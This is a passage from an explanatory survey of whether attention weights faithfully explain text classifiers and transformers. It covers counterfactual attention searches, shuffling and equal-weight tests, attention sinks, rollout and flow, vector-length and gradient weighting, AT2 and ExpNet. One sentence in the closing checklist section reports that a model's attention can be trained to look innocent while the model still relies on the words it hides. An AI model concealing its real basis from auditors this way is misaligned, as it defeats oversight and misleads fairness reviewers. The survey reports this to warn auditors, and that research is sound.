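These classifiers output an average of the words' pushes p_i, weighted by the attention weights a_i, so S = Σ a_i p_i. Alternative weights only have to sum to 1 and give the same S. With n words, these two equations leave n − 2 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output, or 177 for an average film review of 179 tokens.

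Brunner, Liu and colleagues prove a general version in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). If the layer averages n vectors of d dimensions, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the average, while still summing to one. They can also stay non-negative, because the softmax makes every weight positive and a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive.

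The three-word text from the previous section had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, pushes of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and an output of 0.37. Here n − 2 is 1, so the alternatives lie on a line:

(0.7 − 3t, 0.2 + 1.1t, 0.1 + 1.9t)

At t = 0.233, the weights are about 0, 0.457 and 0.543, and the output is still 0.37. Word 1 has gone from most of the attention to none, and the divergence from the original weights is 0.35.

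The example also suggests when distant alternatives exist. Two words are enough if one pushes more than S and the other less, because some mix of them then gives exactly S. A long review almost always contains such a pair among the words with little attention. A note about a diabetic patient may not, because if only one or two words push strongly towards "diabetes" and all the others push less than S, no mix of the others can reach S.

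The tolerance of 0.01 makes the search even easier for confident predictions. If the probability is 0.01, every output below −3.9 is within the tolerance, so weights that make the output twice as negative still count as giving the same prediction.

The small effect of random shuffles needs another explanation, since a shuffle doesn't search for a suitable alternative. A likely reason, reported by Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, is that the word vectors within a text tend to point in similar directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the text's average vector, where 1 means the same direction. For LSTMs, the kind of recurrent encoder used in these experiments, the average similarity was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset. If the vectors are nearly alike, the pushes may be too.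 With pushes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, for example, the output stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the weights are.

When they trained LSTMs to produce more varied vectors, the vectors' similarity on film reviews fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the weights then changed predictions more. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, propose a related remedy that keeps each vector close to the word it stands for. They see it as a good sign when predictions become sensitive to the weights, because fewer alternative explanations remain.

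### Weights that a model can actually produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them. That part uses the same parameters for all texts, while the search chose new weights for each text. The 25,000 training reviews contain about 4.5 million attention weights, and Jain and Wallace didn't show that any single model could produce the alternatives. They acknowledge that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes the same condition in a formal definition, which counts alternative weights only if the attention head can compute them.

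Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, training minimised

distance between the predictions − λ · divergence between the weights

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. (For training they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.) The table shows the most accurate models with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

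| Data | F1, original model | F1, new model | Distance between predictions | Divergence between weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The new models were about as accurate as the originals. Models trained only to copy the originals' predictions (λ = 0) still differed from them by 0.008 to 0.032, so attending to other words added little to the difference. For film reviews, a higher λ raised the divergence in attention weights to 0.615 while F1 stayed at 0.905, but for diabetes F1 fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence (0.646).

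These results partly support Jain and Wallace, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge, but they also show that the text-by-text search exaggerated how freely the weights can change. In "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained model still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test shows much. A model that has to copy another model's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns, which limits how different its attention can become. A large divergence also doesn't show that the new weights are unreasonable, since attention could have moved from one negative word to another.

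More fundamentally, finding a second model doesn't prove that the first model's map was wrong. The models x_1 and x_2 always agree on the earlier table with identical columns, but faithful explanations of them differ.

### Turning the test into a score

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turn this kind of training into a single number called AtteFa. They train one model to keep the predictions and change the attention, with equal emphasis on both, and compute

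AtteFa = (distance between predictions / 0.5) / (divergence between weights / 0.693)

with an upper limit of 1. (They count only one of the two label probabilities, so the largest possible distance is 0.5.) A score near 0 means that the attention changed a lot and the predictions hardly did.

On the real datasets, LSTM classifiers scored between 0.01 and 0.12, while models that process each word separately scored between 0.19 and 0.44. Amini and Kosseim explain the gap with the example text "football is life". An LSTM can copy the evidence from "football" into the vector for "is" and then attend to "is", which a model that processes words separately can't do.

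They also made artificial texts of 50 to 100 words and controlled how many of the words were informative. The word-by-word model scored 0.82 with a single informative word, 0.27 when a quarter of the words were informative, and almost 0 when three quarters were. The LSTM scored only 0.03 even with a single informative word.

The higher scores are hard to interpret. In all nine runs with one informative word, the word-by-word model trained to attend differently had an F1 of 0 or 0.66, which is what a model gets by giving every text the same label. Such a model loses only half of the prediction term and can get all of the other term by changing the attention completely, so weighting the two terms equally favors this result. A score of about 0.5 can therefore just mean that training produced a model that no longer makes useful predictions. AtteFa also describes what a type of model could do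 on a dataset, so it can't show that the attention map of one trained model is reliable. Amini and Kosseim limit it to classifiers with two labels and a single attention head.

### Whether the model needs attention, and whether it is stable

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test is to train the classifier with equal weights for all words.

| Data | F1 with trained attention | F1 with equal weights |
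| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They argue that if a model does just as well without attention, changing the weights should be expected to have little effect, and the dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They dropped the two topic datasets from their later tests for this reason.

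However, a model that could have managed without attention may still use it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, also made the weights equal after training. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when the weights had been equal from the start. On AG News, both drops were small (0.7 and 0.1). The drop after training is the relevant one for a map of a finished model.

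Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. The attention weights stayed similar on the film-review sentences but varied widely on notes from patients without diabetes. This makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search found weights far from the originals for such notes. It is also a problem for anyone who uses one attention map to learn about the notes, because the map may be right about its own model while another seed could have highlighted other words.

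### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

If attention weights identify informative words, they should be useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple classifier that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average of the results. They set the weights for each text in advance and kept them fixed in training and testing. The table gives F1 scores.

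| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model predicted better with the original LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the weights of the LSTM trained to attend differently, except for anemia. On the two film-review datasets, those weights were even worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention contains real information about which words matter.

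That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. The LSTM processes the whole text before the weights are computed, so the weights can carry information about its prediction. If it gives high weight to "great" in reviews it classifies as positive and to "bad" in reviews it classifies as negative, the simple model gets part of the answer from the weights.

The poor results in the last row could also come from weights that suit the LSTM they were trained with. An LSTM trained to attend to "is" may have moved the evidence from "football" into its vector for "is". The same weights would be useless to a model whose vector for "is" represents only that word.

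### Tasks with two texts

Most of these experiments use tasks that involve classifying a single text. Vashishth and colleagues compared such tasks with tasks that involve two texts, such as a question and a passage. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy | Equal weights from the start | Weights shuffled after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
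| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7% | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4% | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| Questions that require one fact (bAbI) | 96.1% | −44.4 | −67.8 |

The design of the models explains much of the difference. For sentence pairs, the classifier receives just a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects only the weights. When the weights are equal, the classifier has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy drops to about 34%, the same as guessing among three labels.

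Other results fit this pattern. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with different attention weights for question answering and sentence pairs, but the method failed to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the search tended to move attention to another occurrence of the correct answer, which barely changes the explanation.

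Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one, where they say it acts only as a gate. The large drops are weaker evidence for the claim about two texts than they seem. They show that the model needs the weights as a whole, but not that the word with the highest weight matters most. For sentence pairs, attention agreed only modestly with the effects of deleting words.

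They also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but shuffling only reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84%. For bAbI questions, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%. The film-review maps were therefore plausible, even though the model's accuracy depended little on those particular weights.

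### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of alternatives doesn't refute it. A simple example supports their point. The model f = 2x_1 + x_2 outputs 3 for both (1, 1) and (0, 3), but x_1 still contributes 2 to the first output.

As with the two dogs, a text can contain more evidence than the model needs. Naim and Asher make this point in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) about film reviews with several favourable passages. Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply and think a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations, though they allow that others may accept one that is sufficient.

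Which conclusion survives depends on what someone means by an explanation:

- **The only set of words that could have produced the prediction.** Jain and Wallace are right that attention usually doesn't provide this for LSTM classifiers of single texts, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained models support them.
- **A faithful account of what this model relied on.** The search for distant weights proves little here, because alternatives can exist for any weighted average. The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence. If random reassignments of the weights hardly change a prediction, the particular weights can't explain much about it.
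- **A plausible account.** Alternatives are no objection at all, but only human judges can test plausibility.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from Jain and Wallace's results that observing one attention pattern doesn't prove that the pattern was necessary. This claim is weaker than the one in Jain and Wallace's title, and their experiments support it better.

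Brunner and colleagues proposed making the weights unique by removing the part that has no effect on the output, and Naim and Asher modified the calculation so that the remaining weights still sum to 1. In the three-word text, every set of weights on the line then reduces to about 0.333, 0.335 and 0.332. These weights are unique, but they barely distinguish the words, even though the words contributed 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10 to the original output.

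### Before showing anyone an attention map

An attention map is poor evidence in a fairness audit, because, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed, a model's attention can be trained to look innocent while the model still uses the words it hides. For other uses of a text classifier's map, these checks take little work:

1. **Decide what the reader should learn from the map.** If the reader wants to know which words mattered, follow the advice in *The elephant in the interpretability room* and use a method that scores the input directly.
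2. **Make the weights equal in the finished model** and measure its accuracy. If it hardly falls, the map describes a step that the model doesn't need.
3. **Shuffle the weights of the text on display** 100 times. Record the change in the raw output as well as in the probability, because a probability near 0 or 1 can hide a large change. If both barely move, don't present the map as the reason for the prediction.
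4. **Delete the highlighted words and rerun the model**, then do the same with equally many random words. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) includes a check of this kind: it highlights sentences in legal cases by their attention scores, then tests how the predictions change without the top sentences.
5. **Retrain with several random seeds** if the map is supposed to support a claim about the data. Report only the words that most of the models highlight.
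6. **Label the map accurately.** "Words with the highest attention weights" is correct, while "reasons for the prediction" claims more than the weights can show.

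## Attention in transformers and large language models

Most of the classifiers in the dispute over attention had a single attention layer, but transformers have many. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so for a text of 100 tokens it computes 144 tables of 100 × 100 weights. An analyst who wants one score per token has to combine these 1.44 million weights into 100 scores.

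The weights also leave out a direct path through the network. A transformer layer doesn't replace a token's vector with the weighted sum from the attention step. It adds the sum to the vector:

new vector of token i = old vector of token i + Σ_j a_ij f(x_j)

Here a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and f(x_j) is token j's vector after the head has transformed it. With several heads, the layer adds one such sum per head. A residual connection carries each token's own information to the next layer even if the token's attention weight on itself is zero.

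### Heavy weights on tokens with little content

In many transformers, much of the attention goes to tokens that mean almost nothing. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these tokens attention sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads. In BERT, the sinks are punctuation marks and the special tokens that mark the start of a text and the end of a segment. In vision transformers, they are patches of plain background.

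A common explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so the weight still has to go somewhere when no token is relevant. In a language model, the first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9, and that token's transformed vector is nearly zero. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the head adds about a tenth of what it would add if they had all the weight. A heat map of the weights would show the first token as dominant, although it contributes almost nothing itself.

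Removing the sink would still change the output a lot, because the softmax would spread the 0.9 over the other tokens and make the head's contribution ten times as large. Su and colleagues report that language models break down when software discards the first tokens to save memory. A leave-one-out score for such a token can therefore be high even though the token has no content. It is safer to keep sinks in the input, omit them from the displayed map, and note the omission in the caption.

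An analyst can find sinks by adding up the weights that each token receives from all tokens. The average total is 1, because the weights from each token sum to 1. Su and colleagues describe a rule that flags totals far above this average, and give 1,000 as an example threshold. No total can reach 1,000 in a text with fewer than 1,000 tokens, so most prompts need a much lower threshold.

Sinks also differ between models. They emerge during training, and a higher learning rate makes them stronger. Some recent models are designed to weaken them. Qwen3-Next can scale down the output of the attention step, and GPT-OSS has a learned term that absorbs spare attention. Differences between two models' attention maps may therefore reflect how the models handle spare attention rather than how they use the text.

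### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights of late layers, which apply to already mixed vectors, back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the weights of all heads in each layer, which gives one table W per layer.
2. Average each table with the identity matrix I, so that A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity represents the direct path.
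3. Multiply the tables, from the last layer back to the first. Row i of the product contains token i's scores for the input tokens.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers:

| | Attention weights | After averaging with the identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, token 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Layer 1, token 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Layer 2, token 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
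| Layer 2, token 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) |

For token 1, the product is 0.6 · (0.95, 0.05) + 0.4 · (0.25, 0.75) = (0.67, 0.33), so rollout attributes two thirds of token 1's final vector to token 1 itself. The last layer alone gives (0.2, 0.8), which would suggest that the vector comes mostly from token 2.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 0.5, which is correct only if the direct path and the attention step contribute equally. If attention contributed only a tenth, the same attention weights would give (0.91, 0.09). The attention weights don't show which split is right.

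Rollout also favours early tokens in models that generate text, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. After two layers, rollout gives the third token the row (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The first token scores higher than the second, although the third token attends equally to both in each layer. With 12 such layers, the first token's score rises to 0.94. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying their methods to such models.

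### Attention flow

Their other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the most that could flow between it and the final vector. The smallest weight on a path limits how much that path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

In the two-token example, 0.6 can flow to input token 1 through the first token's vector in layer 1, and 0.25 through the second token's vector, for a total of 0.85. Input token 2 gets 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The scores don't sum to 1 because the algorithm computes each one separately. After rescaling, they are 0.65 and 0.35, close to the rollout result.

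Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation for rollout by 4 and for flow by 16. For this reason, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights can't be. The proof concerns a game defined on the attention graph, so it doesn't show that the flows divide up the model's output.

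### Do the corrections help?

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the attention scores with gradients and with the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown word" token. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Scores | Replacement, layer 1 | Replacement, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
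| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both corrections agree much better with the effects of replacement than raw attention does. But the raw weights of the first layer agree almost as well (0.69).

The first-layer results also show how fragile these correlations are. The scores come from the row of a special classification token, whose final vector determines the prediction. In layer 1, averaging with the identity matrix moves that token up the ranking and leaves the other tokens in the same order, yet the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32.

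The improvement was very small on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT. Over 100 texts, the correlation with gradients at the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow are therefore better than the last layer's weights alone, but there is little evidence that they are good enough for an audit.

Both methods also produce the same map for every label, because the weights don't depend on which label the analyst asks about. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical.

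### Weighting by vector length

Rollout assumes that a token with twice the weight contributes twice as much. In the earlier classifiers, the token's push towards a label mattered too, but inside a transformer a vector has no direct push, because later layers still have to process it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use its length instead:

score of token j for token i = ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖

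If a separator token has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, it scores 0.3. A noun with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5 scores 1.0, so it ranks above the separator despite its lower weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This supports the view that BERT's heads use the separator when they have nothing to add. The pattern also explains an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words.

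Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. A map of the weights therefore makes "the" look more influential than it is. In a translation model, the corrected scores matched German words to their English counterparts more accurately.

The correction takes little extra computation and makes sense wherever someone would otherwise show raw weights. However, length doesn't capture direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. A long vector may also have no effect if later layers don't use it.

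### Weighting by gradients and passing relevance backwards

Gradients can account for the later layers. Eggen and colleagues describe a method by Barkan and colleagues that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a label's score with respect to that weight. It sets negative gradients to zero and averages the products over all heads and layers. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 1.5 therefore contributes more (0.30) than a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1 (0.06). Unlike rollout, the method produces a separate map for each label.

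Setting negative gradients to zero hides the evidence against the label, a serious problem for someone trying to understand a wrong prediction. Like other gradient scores, the product also describes only the effects of small changes.

Eggen and colleagues then use these products to define games for Shapley values. In the simplest version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of the products for the classification token's attention to them. A token therefore adds the same amount to any set it joins, so its Shapley value equals its own product. Shapley values can differ from the products only in games where tokens interact.

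Relevance propagation starts from the score of one label and passes it back through the network. At each step, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5, so the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey call this a conservation rule. They note that in simple networks with ReLU layers and no constant terms, a common version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input, so conservation alone does not guarantee a better explanation.

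*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adapts this idea to transformers. It computes a relevance score for each head in each layer, combines the scores with gradients, removes the negative contributions, and carries the result through the layers. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, the resulting maps isolate the animal that matches the label, whereas rollout's maps are noisy. That paper criticizes rollout for ignoring residual connections and nonlinear functions. It is right about the nonlinear functions, but rollout does include residual connections, with a fixed weight.

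Maps that outline the right animal are plausible but not necessarily faithful. The 2020 paper also criticises Abnar and Zuidema for not testing rollout against relevance labels that are independent of the network. This objection seems misplaced for faithfulness, because such labels can't show what the network relied on.

### Switching off heads

Researchers can test whether an attention head matters, rather than scoring tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews experiments that set a head's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measure the change in accuracy. The average is usually better because an output of zero may never occur in normal use.

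In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested BERT's 144 heads in this way and found that most contributed little. The heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important. The same year, Voita and colleagues found that heads with large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, and that some heads with smaller weights were essential for rare words.

A head may also seem unimportant because another head does the same job, as with the two dogs. Testing every pair of BERT's heads would detect this but take 10,296 evaluations instead of 144.

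These results explain why averaging over heads works badly. The average counts every head equally, including the many that hardly affect the output.

### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from experiments. It scores a sentence in the prompt of a language model by

score of sentence s = Σ_h θ_h · Attn_h(s)

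The sum runs over all heads in all layers. Attn_h(s) is head h's total attention to the tokens of sentence s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is a coefficient for that head. The procedure has two stages. The analyst first learns the coefficients, once per language model:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half or so of the tokens from the attention layers, 32 times, and record the answer's probability p each time.
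3. Add up the scores of the tokens that remain, and choose the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with ln(p/(1 − p)).

To score a new text, the analyst then only has to read the attention weights and apply the formula. An example with two heads shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention of head 1 (coefficient 5) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
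| Attention of head 2 (coefficient 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| AT2 score | 1.50 | 0.31 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a case in which Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, mentioning distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly these numbers in the article, while two other heads attended to unrelated passages. Simply averaging attention across the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

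The researchers tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions, and the way a reasoning model's answers depend on its intermediate reasoning. They used two removal tests, the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat both plain averaging and a gradient method. It performed about as well as fitting a new linear model for each text using many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly.

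Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The heads that mattered followed no common pattern across models, so an analyst can't pick a good layer in advance. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread throughout.

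Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 model runs. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas scoring it by separate deletions takes at least 32 runs. AT2 therefore starts to save computation after about 2,000 texts if the alternative uses 32 deletions per text, or after about 250 if it uses 256.

In another test, the researchers used the scores to shorten prompts. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model the same question again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two passages, this improved the answers more than selecting passages with 32 deletions or with plain averaging did.

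AT2 has limits that more training data wouldn't remove. Its scores add up, so it can't represent the overlap between two articles that contain the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention affects the probabilities of all the possible next words, not just the one the model produces. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when the answer is "cat".

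### Learning from human highlights

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, which also learns token scores from attention patterns but uses a different kind of label. For each token, ExpNet takes two numbers from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, the attention from the classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. A small neural network turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important.

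ExpNet is trained on texts in which the words that justify the correct label are marked. People marked these words for one of the three datasets. For the other two, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts, and people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table shows how well the highlights matched the human ones, measured by F1.

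| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but random tokens beat all 12 existing methods on the ungrammatical sentences. One reason may be that each existing method had to mark 15 tokens per sentence on that task, which covers every token in a short sentence, while ExpNet could mark any number. ExpNet's lead over random tokens on this task is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for its score starts at 0.389. In a test that depends only on the ranking of the tokens, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

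These labels measure plausibility. If BERT classified a review by a stray character that accompanies positive reviews in the training data, people would still mark "excellent", and ExpNet learns to predict what people mark. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the sounder standard where the stakes are high, because removal tests feed the model unnatural text. Removal tests do have this problem, but a method trained to match human highlights is least useful in cases like the stray character, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. AT2 learns from similar inputs, and its scores mean something different only because its labels are different.

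### Raising the attention to function words

Another kind of experiment changes the attention weights and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this for function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation. They hypothesised that these tokens relay information across a sentence, so more attention to them should help the model use earlier context.

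They added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. A constant of 2 raised attention to function words five tokens back by 16 to 24%. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with improvements shown as positive numbers.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain (at best +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
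| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior and doesn't drive it. They think function words matter because of the information in their vectors. As support, they report that inserting commas between content words hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. But they put the random words in random places, so position could explain the difference.

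The intervention was also fairly weak. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its share of attention by 7.4 before rescaling, but the final rise was 16 to 24%, which suggests that the softmax cancelled most of the change. The researchers checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, where they acknowledge that attention sinks may have absorbed the change. The outcome is also hard to interpret because the paper uses "degradation" for both the decline of attention with distance and worse predictions.

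All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The evidence of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B is only tentative, as the paper says, because it comes from two seeds. The mixed results for OPT-1.3B could be partly due to chance, since the researchers tested many distances and several settings.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models could recall a made-up name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials and OPT-1.3B in 84%. LLaMA's attention declined more steeply with distance, so its lower score is what the decline would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the results run the opposite way. Better evidence for their claim is that both models recalled more at longer distances, even though their attention to distant tokens was lower. This evidence is still uncertain,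 because the facts were also further apart in those trials.

### What this adds to the dispute

The evidence against using averaged attention weights for attribution in transformers is stronger than the evidence against using the single set of weights in earlier classifiers. The average includes attention sinks and many heads that hardly matter, and it worked for some language models but failed for others.

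AT2 shows that attention weights still contain a good deal of information about what the model relied on. It uses the same weights as the plain average, so it does better only because it treats the heads differently. This fits both Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention carries information about importance and Jain and Wallace's view that the raw weights are a poor explanation.

The null results of the July 2026 study don't contradict AT2, because the study changed all heads by the same amount, including those that would have had little or no effect on AT2's scores. AT2 also doesn't show that attention to a sentence causes the answer, since a head could attend to relevant sentences while other parts of the network produce the answer. A more direct test would be to change only the weights of the heads with the largest coefficients and check whether the answer changes.

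AT2 makes sense for someone who has to score thousands of texts from one model and can access its attention weights. They should still delete the highest-scoring sentences in a random sample of those texts to check the scores, and relearn the coefficients whenever the model changes. For a handful of texts, deleting sentences is simpler than using AT2.
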